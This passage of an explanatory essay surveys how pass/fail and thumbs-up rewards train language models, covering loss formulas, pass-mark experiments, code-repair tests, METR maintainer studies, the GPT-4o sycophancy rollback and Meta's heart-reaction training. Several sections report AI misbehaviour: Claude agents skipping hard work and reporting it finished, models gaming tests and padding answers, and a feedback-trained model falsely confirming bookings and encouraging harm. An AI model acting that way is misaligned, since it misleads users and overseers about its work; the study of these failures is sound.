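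Suppose such a policy gives a barely passing answer 60% of the time, an excellent answer 6%, and a failing answer 34%. Both passing answers have the same advantage, but the barely passing one is ten times as common, so its logit initially grows ten times as fast. By the time the policy passes 99% of the time, the excellent answer's share has fallen to 1.5%.

This calculation leaves out the penalty and any sampling error, and it assumes that making one answer more likely has no direct effect on similar ones. In a real language model, a good answer and an excellent one have a lot in common, so reinforcing the good one may also make the excellent one more likely. Still, the direction of the result is consistent with *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a policy towards a single outcome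 and that the penalty only resists this push.

### KTO and BCO

Some methods train the policy on a stored collection of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without generating new answers or using a reward model. The best known is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, *KTO*, 2024), named after the two psychologists behind prospect theory. Under that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further gain matters less to them.

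KTO measures how far training has raised the probability of an answer y to a prompt x:

r = ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the policy and π₀ the starting model. The loss for one answer is

thumbs up: w₊[1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

thumbs down: w₋[1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

where σ is the logistic function, w₊ and w₋ are weights, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, that is, the average of r over the policy's own answers. If training makes everything it has seen more likely in a crude way, z₀ rises as well and the loss hardly improves. To lower the loss, the policy has to pick out what distinguishes the thumbs-up answers.

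Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy throughout training. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a batch with the answer to another prompt, average r over these mismatched pairs, and set the result to zero if it is negative. They say this estimate is biased, but argue that people's sense of what to expect is biased too.

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, proposed soon afterwards, treats the policy as a pass/fail classifier with βr as its score:

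thumbs up: −ln σ(βr − δ)

thumbs down: −v(x) ln σ(δ − βr)

The shift δ is the midpoint between the average scores of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers. The weight v(x) corrects for the two kinds of label coming from different prompts. For example, a model that writes well and codes badly gets its thumbs up on writing and its thumbs down on code.

If a thumbs-up answer scores u above the reference point, training reinforces it in proportion to σ(u)[1 − σ(u)] in KTO and to 1 − σ(u) in BCO.

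| Distance u | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

KTO and BCO both train the model very little on a thumbs-up answer once it has become much more likely. KTO also trains very little on a thumbs-up answer that has become much less likely, whereas BCO trains most strongly on such answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's behaviour as a protection against wrong labels, but warn that it may also prevent the model from learning answers that are merely hard to learn.

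The fading happens at the same point for a bare pass as for an excellent answer. With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, u reaches 3 when r reaches 30. For an answer of 300 tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time), this means making each token about 10% more likely. In the running example, under either loss and for any β up to 1, a policy that could set each answer's probability separately would do best by doubling the probability of every pass and dropping the fails. The average quality would again be 7.5.

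When KTO's reference point, z₀, rises, it changes how much each stored answer contributes to training but not the answer's label. It therefore doesn't work like a pass mark that rises as the model improves, and an old thumbs up on a mediocre answer still pushes the model towards producing it.

When most answers pass, the few thumbs down receive much of the total weight in training. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the labels so that the thumbs up count, in total, between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the thumbs down. With nine thumbs up for every thumbs down, each thumbs down should therefore count six to nine times as much as each thumbs up. In the GRPO example, the single failure also counted more, at seven times as much as each pass.

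Each team's loss did better in its own tests. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's curve with a logarithmic one like BCO's, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school maths fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. Removing the reference point lowered the score by 4 points. On one dataset of conversations, Jung and colleagues found that KTO gained only about half as much as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons. A BCO-style loss with the shift performed about as well as DPO or better. The datasets and tests differed, so it isn't clear which curve is better in general.

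Neither loss requires the developer to treat all passes alike. For ratings on a finer scale, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest counting scores above a threshold as thumbs up and giving extreme scores more weight, which would favour the 9 over the 6. In some of their experiments, Jung and colleagues counted only the top helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs up.

### Raters who disagree near the mark

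Real raters are less consistent than the one assumed so far. If they sometimes fail an answer just above the passing mark, a better answer passes more often, so it gets more reward on average even though each label is only pass or fail.

Suppose the chance of a pass is σ(q − m), where q is the answer's quality and m is the mark, and suppose each unit of quality costs the policy 0.05 in reward. The policy should keep improving until one more unit of quality adds no more to the pass rate than it costs:

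σ(q − m)[1 − σ(q − m)] = 0.05

The solution above the mark is q − m ≈ 2.9, where about 95% of answers pass. With a penalty of 0.01, q − m is about 4.6 and 99% pass. Each tenfold cut in the penalty adds roughly 2.3 to q − m. On this account, training for a pass moves the policy well above the mark.

The margin depends on how noisy the raters are. With a penalty of 0.05, halving the noise would give a margin of 1.8 units, and doubling it would give 4.1. If the rater is perfectly consistent, the best policy sits exactly at the pass mark. The argument therefore applies much better to human thumbs-up ratings than to software tests, which usually return the same verdict on the same code every time.

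The result also depends on the size and form of the penalty on quality. The calculation assumes a fixed penalty per unit, while in practice it might apply to long answers or to moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is too large, the policy does best by giving low-quality answers. With a mark of 5 and a penalty of 0.15 per unit, an answer of quality 0 earns more than any answer that usually passes. With no penalty, the policy should keep improving indefinitely, but going from 5 units above the mark to 6 raises the pass rate by only 0.4 percentage points. At 5 units above, about 95% of groups of eight would consist entirely of passes, so GRPO would rarely have any difference in reward to learn from.

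A noisy rater also raises average quality in the running example, where only the penalty is subtracted from the reward. With β = 0.1, the best policy's average rises from 7.5 to about 8.5. Imitation gives a lower average after one round, about 7.2, because the rater passes some bad answers. But filtering keeps removing more bare passes than excellent answers, and after ten rounds with fresh ratings the average is about 8.6.

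The penalty has to be weak for small differences in pass rate to count. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a condition for a version of the penalty that penalises the policy for abandoning the starting model's behaviour. Suppose the starting model uses two strategies equally often, one passing 99% of the time and the other 95%. The condition guarantees that the better strategy will end up with at least 95% of the probability if the penalty's weight, β, is 0.004 or less. This might also happen with a stronger penalty, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

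Two further assumptions seem more doubtful to me than the numbers, because they concern the raters. The logistic curve never reaches 1, which implies that some rater would fail any answer, however good. If the strictest rater passes everything above 8, the labels don't reward improvement past 8. The argument also assumes that higher quality is what makes a doubtful pass safe. If raters are less sure to pass short answers than long ones, the policy will learn to make its passes safer by writing longer answers.

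### When the reward is nearly flat

Pass and fail labels are an extreme case of a flat reward when nearly all of them are passes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied flat rewards in general in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They measure flatness by how much the reward varies among the answers the policy is likely to give, which they call the reward variance. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of this variance. This applies to both the true reward and the learned one.

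The variance of a pass/fail reward is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. All else equal, starting from 99% instead of 50% makes the minimum training time about 2.9 times as long. The real slowdown may be much larger.

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still score the policy's usual answers almost the same. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow, while an almost entirely inaccurate model can train the policy quickly if it scores one excellent answer much higher than everything else. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate logit for every answer.

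They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using another reward model's scores as the true reward in place of people's preferences. They trained five ordinary reward models and built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the increase in true reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28.

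The evidence comes from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to show the effect. The advantage of high variance was also temporary. Training on a learned reward could beat training on the true reward for the first couple of passes, but with longer training its benefit levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. High variance also didn't help much when the reward was wrong. Among four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but didn't raise the true reward the most.

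How flat the reward is also depends on the model being trained. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can work well for one policy and be nearly useless for another, because the two policies give different answers. Pass and fail labels that separate a weak model's answers may separate hardly any of a strong model's, so a developer who reuses the same test for several generations of models gets less from it each time. A developer might, however, want the reward to be flat above some level to guard against overoptimisation.

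### Middling answers that hold training back

Razin and colleagues treat the size of the reward gaps as the main issue. Shang and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found that some wrong rewards are harmless and others help.

A wrong reward usually does little harm if it is below the policy's current average reward, because training makes the answer less likely anyway. The only important exception is when the answer is really the best available. Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives also matter little, because an answer's effect on training is proportional to its probability. For the same reason, correctly rewarding brilliant answers has little effect if the policy hardly ever gives them.

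The helpful errors involve mediocre answers. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. The policy was initially more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. Training on the true rewards drew the policy to the mediocre answer, where it stalled. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 as well, the policy moved straight to the best one. They prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The delay can be worse if the two answers have opposing features, and may disappear if they have similar ones.

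The problem is worse than in the simulation if a pass/fail rater accepts answers that are barely good enough, because those answers then earn the full reward and training doesn't push the policy towards better ones. Failing them could therefore help, even though the rater considers them acceptable. But the policy must already produce some answers that meet the higher standard, or every answer will fail and all the answers in each group will again get the same label.

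Shang and colleagues tried something similar by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two added instructions in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the model could learn only the easy one with half points, but could learn both with the stricter reward. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some further cases, the model learned both instructions quickly with half points and the stricter reward failed, so a gap in difficulty doesn't by itself determine which reward works better.

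Middle grades can cause the same problem. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a small network to walk through a maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for an error and something in between for retreating to a safe square nearby. The network soon retreated every time when retreating earned 0.4, but stopped retreating when it earned only 0.1. The researchers prove that the training update shrinks towards zero as any one outcome approaches certainty, so a network that has learned to settle for the middle grade is hard to train out of it.

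Their remedy is to reward the logarithm of two probabilities:

(1 − c) ln P(success) + c ln P(no error)

The weight c, between 0 and 1, sets how much avoiding errors counts. The logarithm of the success probability falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the objective keeps pushing the policy towards success even when it almost always retreats. On a set of competition maths problems where the model could say "I don't know", this objective cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

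The same formula could apply to ratings of fail, acceptable and excellent, with "excellent" as the success and "fail" as the error, though Arora and colleagues didn't test it on human ratings. It would still need some excellent answers. If every answer in a sampled group is rated acceptable, their algorithm weights them all equally and the update is zero.

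## Do trained models stop at the pass mark?

A model trained on pass and fail labels gets no extra reward for improving an answer that already passes, so we might expect it to stop improving there. The clearest test is to train the same model several times with different pass marks and measure how good its answers become. Researchers have done this with models that locate objects in images and videos. Evidence from programming and from everyday work with AI agents is less direct, because a model can fall short there for other reasons: it may be unable to do better, its training may have penalised long answers, or the tests may not measure the quality in question.

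### Moving the pass mark

To locate an object, a model draws a box around it, and a program compares this box with the correct one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect box scores 1, and a box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5. Researchers can set a pass/fail reward at any IoU score and still measure how accurate the passing boxes are.

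*One RL to See Them All* (2025) compared fixed pass marks of 0.5 and 0.99 for a 7-billion-parameter model. With a mark of 0.5, the model learned quickly but later got worse. Late in training, its boxes often drifted among several rough positions that all earned the reward, instead of tightening around the object. With a mark of 0.99, the boxes were more precise, but the model learned much more slowly because few early attempts passed. The researchers avoided both problems by raising the mark during training, from 0.85 to 0.95 and then to 0.99. With a looser schedule that ended at 0.85, performance levelled off.

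This is close to what we would expect if the model treats a pass as a target. Lack of ability can't explain the plateau, because the same model did better with a stricter final mark. A penalty on length can't explain it either, since a tight box takes no more text to describe than a loose one. Stopping at the mark wouldn't by itself explain the drift. But if every box above the mark earns the same reward, training doesn't correct changes that loosen the boxes, as long as they still pass.

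*OPERA* (2026) tried three marks for a system that finds an object in a video from a sentence describing it, then traces its outline. The last column gives a standard accuracy score for the outlines, out of 100.

| Pass mark (IoU) | Reward during training | Outline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Settled near 0.75 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | Rose from 0.48 to 0.80 | 53.3 |
| 0.7 | Stayed near 0.20 for the first 1,500 steps | 21.0 |

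With a pass mark of 0.3, a box that contains the whole object can cover up to 3.3 times the object's area and still pass, and the model's boxes were too large. With a pass mark of 0.7, too few attempts passed for the model to learn much.

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, also report that a policy trained with one cut-off can do well at that level and remain poor at higher ones. Their alternative, TailRL, uses every possible cut-off at once. At each one, the answers in a group that beat it share one unit of credit, so a level that few answers reach is worth more to each of them. If the answers of quality 3, 6 and 9 from the first section score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, their credits are:

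quality 3: 0.3/3 = 0.10

quality 6: 0.10 + 0.3/2 = 0.25

quality 9: 0.25 + 0.3/1 = 0.55

The answer that scored 9 gets more than twice as much credit as the one that scored 6, whereas a pass mark of 5 would give them the same reward. But TailRL needs a fine-grained measure of quality. If the only scores are 0 and 1, any answer that beats one cut-off also beats all the others, so these two answers would get equal credit.

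A model can stop at an adequate result even when its reward is fine-grained. In one of Ramasubramanian and colleagues' experiments, models had to make programs run faster. Those trained with GRPO or a similar method, which maximise the average reward, ended up copying the original program, a safe choice because an unchanged program still works. A model trained with TailRL achieved an average speedup of 7.7 times when the researchers took the best of 1,024 attempts.

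These experiments varied the pass mark but not the wording of the label. Whether the developer calls a pass "acceptable" or "excellent" makes no difference in this kind of training, because the policy receives only a number. The wording could matter indirectly with human raters, who would probably set a higher pass mark for "excellent".

### Repairs that pass the tests

Programming tests, a common source of pass/fail rewards, measure whether a program works but not whether it is easy to maintain. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair programs that each had one faulty line, with a reward of 1 if the repaired program passed every test. They also measured edit precision, the share of edited lines that the repair needed. Separately, they asked the models to fix 1,512 bug-free programs, where the right response was to change nothing.

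| Model and reward | Tests passed | Edit precision | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% |
| 4B, tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% |
| 4B, tests and precision | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% |
| 27B, before training | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% |
| 27B, tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% |
| 27B, tests and precision | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% |

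Training on the tests alone made the smaller model much better at passing them and slightly worse at limiting its edits. A 9-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The researchers then made a third of the reward depend on a score that combines edit precision with the share of bugs repaired. The smallest model's precision more than doubled, and its pass rate stayed the same.

The smallest model was therefore able to make short repairs, but training on the tests alone did not reward it for doing so. A penalty on length probably doesn't explain the result, because it would have favoured short edits. The best explanation is that the tests did not measure how tidy a repair was. When every repair in a group passes, only the added score distinguishes a tidy one from a sprawling one. A simpler penalty on the number of edited lines also worked fairly well, raising the smallest model's precision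 to 58.6%, though its pass rate fell to 53.3%.

Zhan and colleagues go further and claim that the test reward teaches models to edit more. On the training problems, the average edit grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines after the pass rate began to level off. On the test problems, though, the 4B and 9B models edited fewer lines after training than before, and only the 27B model edited slightly more.

The result for correct programs is more consistent. After training on the tests, models of all three sizes left fewer of these programs unchanged. But they also broke fewer of them (17.8% against 19.3% for the smallest model), so many of the unnecessary edits did no harm that the tests could detect. A request to fix a program implies that something is wrong with it, which may explain some of the edits.

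### Credit for passing some of the tests

A developer can reward a program for the share of tests it passes, rather than only for passing all of them. This adds reward levels only below a full pass, so a program that passes every test still gets a reward of 1, however well or badly it is written.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards on three models. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with GRPO, a single attempt passed every test 40.6% of the time with the pass/fail reward and 40.9% with partial credit. Qwen3-4B did better with the pass/fail reward, at 46.4% against 44.2%. The two DeepSeek versions also solved nearly the same problems, agreeing on 97% of the 3,521 in the training data.

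Partial credit could have taught the models to write partly correct programs instead of fully correct ones, much as the network in the maze learned to retreat to a safe square. There is a little evidence of this. Models trained with the pass/fail reward solved more problems in all four comparisons, by about two percentage points, when they had 16 attempts at each problem. Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. One small mistake can make a nearly correct program fail many tests, and a program that relies on a crude shortcut can pass many.

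In large software projects, giving partial credit can be worse than giving none. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *CodeLift* that performance collapsed when they rewarded a model for the share of tests it passed. They point out that most tests in a project protect existing features and already pass before the model changes anything. Suppose 95 of 100 tests do this and the other five check the requested change. A model that does nothing earns 0.95, which is more than the 0.94 earned by a model that passes three of the five new tests but breaks four old ones.

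CodeLift groups tests that the same patches fail, and gives a group more weight when fewer kinds of patch pass it. Suppose three of the five new tests are easy and two are hard, and the model writes three kinds of patch. The first passes every test, the second fails the hard tests, and the third fails all five new tests. The shares of tests they pass are 1, 0.98 and 0.95. CodeLift ignores the 95 tests that every patch passes, and gives the easy group a weight of one third and the hard group two thirds. The patches therefore get rewards of 1, 0.33 and 0.

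As the model improves, the tests it always passes lose their weight, which raises the standard. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the trained model solved 38.3% at the first attempt, compared with 34.6% after pass/fail training and 26.0% before any training. Some of the gain may come from a second feature of the method, which gives credit for good intermediate versions of the code. The standard can't rise above the test suite, because all the weights are zero when every patch passes every test.

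### Would a maintainer accept the code?

*Research Update* (2025), from the research organisation METR, examined how often code that passes its tests is good enough for a real project. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. The researchers reviewed 15 of its patches, and none was ready to merge into the project's main code. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch usable.

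In a later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR still found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

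Some of those patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the problem or broke something else, and passed only because the tests missed it. Those mistaken passes don't show whether the model would have gone beyond a genuine one.

METR doesn't claim the models were unable to do better. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the problems. In the 2025 study, the agent couldn't see the tests, so it couldn't have stopped because it saw them pass. If it was doing just enough to pass, it had learned to do so in training. METR's studies can't test this because, unlike Zhan and colleagues, METR didn't compare versions of one model trained with different rewards.

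The 2025 figures suggest instead that passing the tests has little to do with meeting the project's other standards. Patches that failed the tests had formatting problems about as often as those that passed (73% against 75%), and the documentation figures were also similar. This evidence is weak because only four patches passed.

It is unclear whether the gap closes as models improve. METR found that the rate of acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, but the difference was much smaller and uncertain when it counted only models that had led the field on release. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reply to the study, questions whether the acceptance rates show a steady rise. It also notes that models complete half of the tasks that take a person 50 minutes when success means passing the tests, but reach that rate only on 8-minute tasks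 when success means satisfying a maintainer.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for later models. Even among the models studied, the step from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. Training can evidently improve qualities that the tests don't measure, although we can't tell from METR's data which part of the training did so.

### Padding under an exact check

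When an imperfect test passes a bad answer, it is hard to tell whether the test or the reward is at fault. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) removes this uncertainty with a task that a program can grade exactly. A security system allows or blocks a request from an AI agent, and the model has to name the facts that forced the decision. A set of facts is sufficient if it forces the decision whatever the other facts are, and minimal if every fact in it is needed. The model has 30 turns to probe the system with altered requests or check whether a set is sufficient.

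The first reward gave up to 1 point:

- 0.25 for a sufficient set
- 0.25 × the share of the necessary facts that the model named
- 0.15 × the share of the named facts that were relevant
- 0.20 for an exactly minimal set
- 0.15 for answering, and for doing so without a final prompt

Each probe also reduced the reward by 0.01. Within 25 training steps, the share of exactly minimal answers fell from 58% to 33%, and the average number of surplus facts rose from 0.5 to 2. The reward rose by 0.012.

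A minimal answer still scored highest under this formula, so padding raised the expected score only when the model was uncertain. Suppose there is one minimal set, and the model correctly identifies one fact in it but is uncertain whether a second belongs. If the second fact is necessary, including it scores 1 and leaving it out scores 0.425. If it is unnecessary, including it scores 0.725 and leaving it out scores 1. Including the fact therefore gives a higher expected score when the probability that it is necessary is above about 32%. Further checks could resolve the uncertainty, but only if the model used them well.

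The model gave minimal answers more often before this training, so inability doesn't explain the padding. The reward included minimality but gave it too little weight compared with sufficiency. A human grading scheme could have the same fault if a merely adequate answer earned most of the marks.

The researchers then raised the reward for a minimal answer to 0.50 and subtracted 0.05 for each surplus fact. In the example, the model should now include the doubtful fact only if the chance that it's needed is close to one half. Training with this reward didn't reliably improve the answers. In one run, 56% of answers to new cases were minimal, compared with 53% before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second run, which started from a separately trained copy of the model, the share fell to 6%.

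The training did change how the model worked. Before it, the model used 3.5 probes and 25.5 checks per case, and afterwards it used no probes and 30 checks. The reward subtracted a little for each probe and nothing for each check, which could explain the change. The researchers didn't vary the penalty, so this is a guess.

A model can also learn when to stop as a fixed routine. Arunkumar and colleagues trained other copies on worked examples of a search that checks each of ten facts once. These copies still made ten checks when a new security system had only three facts. On three unfamiliar systems, the best copy gave sufficient answers 94% of the time but met the higher standard of a minimal answer only 48% of the time. It met that standard mainly on systems it had practised on.

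### Agents that stop early

On longer and vaguer tasks, nobody can check the result exactly, and a model may stop when its work looks finished. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes this in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), which draws mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially where skipping them wasn't obvious. In its reports, it listed what it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and left out or played down the rest.

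In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a style that would let him interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the model presented the old functions as a way to keep the program compatible with earlier code. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

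That answer is evidence against a simple lack of ability, because the model could tell that the work was incomplete when asked. It also did more of the work when Greenblatt made it follow a checklist and had a separate AI review its work. He is still unsure how much of the behaviour in his examples comes from limited skill.

Training may have penalised long answers or failed those that exceeded the context limit (the most text a model can work with at once), which would explain some of the timing. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it reached that limit. But Opus 4.6 has a limit of a million tokens and tended to stop after 500,000 to 700,000, so the limit alone doesn't explain the timing.

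Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. If a grader notices failed sections but not missing ones, a model scores higher by skipping the risky part and not mentioning it. The pass mark would then apply to how complete the work looks. His observations fit this explanation, but they can't confirm it without details of how Anthropic trained and graded the models.

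There are also signs of a general habit of stopping early. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 further work after it had stopped, it often did the minimum. It invented time limits as reasons to finish, and he found that models used stated budgets in the same way. By contrast, strict checklists made Opus 4.6 spend too long on unproductive steps. A model that could reliably tell when its work was good enough should avoid both problems.

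*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found a similar weakness in search agents, which often kept searching after judging their results useless. The researchers tested several ways of getting them to stop, mainly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when told it could answer without evidence, but it did so regardless of what it had found. Agents that were given a stated budget stopped at the deadline. These models are far smaller than Claude, but the results are a reason not to assume that an agent stops because it has judged its answer good enough.

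Greenblatt's harshest comment is that models often barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks. This is also the hardest of his claims to assess, because no test can show how much better the model could have done and the standard is one reader's opinion. He suspects the cause is partly separate from whatever makes models oversell unfinished work.

Greenblatt's way of using the models also makes these problems more common, because he often runs agents for long periods without supervision, on tasks near the limit of their abilities. He expects much less trouble when a person works closely with a model on ordinary programming. Other people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less but is less competent at loosely specified tasks. A reader commented on his post that AI agents in AI Village, a public experiment, had cheated in a hacking challenge by marking its tasks as complete.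 Greenblatt doesn't think the models are sabotaging their work on purpose.

Greenblatt had only public documents for assessing a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic described it as its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, while he guessed that the improvement was real but not huge. He noted that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to, much like earlier models. How often a model cheats may not rise and fall with how often it stops early.

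Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year the problems he described would be much rarer on tasks equally demanding for the models of that time, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. He was most confident of improvement in agents that stop for no good reason, and less confident of it in those that oversell their work. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree about what counts as good work.

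## What did models learn from users' thumbs up and thumbs down?

A thumbs up doesn't show what the user liked about an answer. They may have liked its accuracy, its warmth or the fact that it agreed with them, and a model trained on the rating can learn any of these. OpenAI trained an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, partly on such ratings. It withdrew the update within days of release because the model had become sycophantic.

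### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

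In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the update's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, says that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users, changed the use of memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

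Several changes can together put a flattering answer ahead of an honest one, even if no single change would. Suppose the primary reward puts the honest answer one point ahead, and each of three changes favours the flattering answer by 0.4 points. Any one change alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.6, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs reward but kept the other changes, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from that reward. Some of the tendency may also predate feedback training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found sycophancy in models with only pretraining, although a later test on OpenAI's base models didn't reproduce that result.

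OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good before the launch, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test tracked sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI launched the model based on the positive results. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs up and thumbs down, which OpenAI had also added to training. A model that had learned to collect approval would do well in both training and the A/B test, so the testers' concerns were more independent evidence than the A/B results.

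OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and add an early trial phase for volunteers. In its first account, it had said it would heavily weight users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain in either account how it would measure that.

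### Hearts as a reward

Researchers at Meta ran a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Love reactions, heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They trained a classifier on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

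| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.1% of replies | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

About one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The version with the 28% gain also lost the most helpfulness, although Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the model kept its helpfulness.

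Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version that gave hearts the most weight learned to say goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered each message with another farewell. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their replies were more cheerful but hardly changed in length, so checking for wordiness would not have revealed the problem.

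The classifier also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people rarely react warmly to being refused. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counter it.

This differs from the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, in which a reward model stops predicting the labels it was trained to predict. Here the prediction held up, and real users did give more hearts. But hearts tracked friendliness and farewells more closely than they tracked help. A more accurate classifier wouldn't have fixed that, and might have learned the link between farewells and hearts sooner.

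Han and colleagues chose hearts because they correlated with user retention. Users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of replies on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the figure was 5%. But this is a correlation among users, and it doesn't show that a model that gets more hearts will retain more users.

A model trained on a different signal can learn nearly the opposite habit. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) optimised a chatbot for several kinds of user reaction. Optimising for whether the user replied produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provocative messages draw replies.

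### Users who reward harmful answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model can learn when users' thumbs up and thumbs down are its only reward. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the simulated thumbs with KTO.

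Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to win approval in all four settings. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and it agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had gone through. When people were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.

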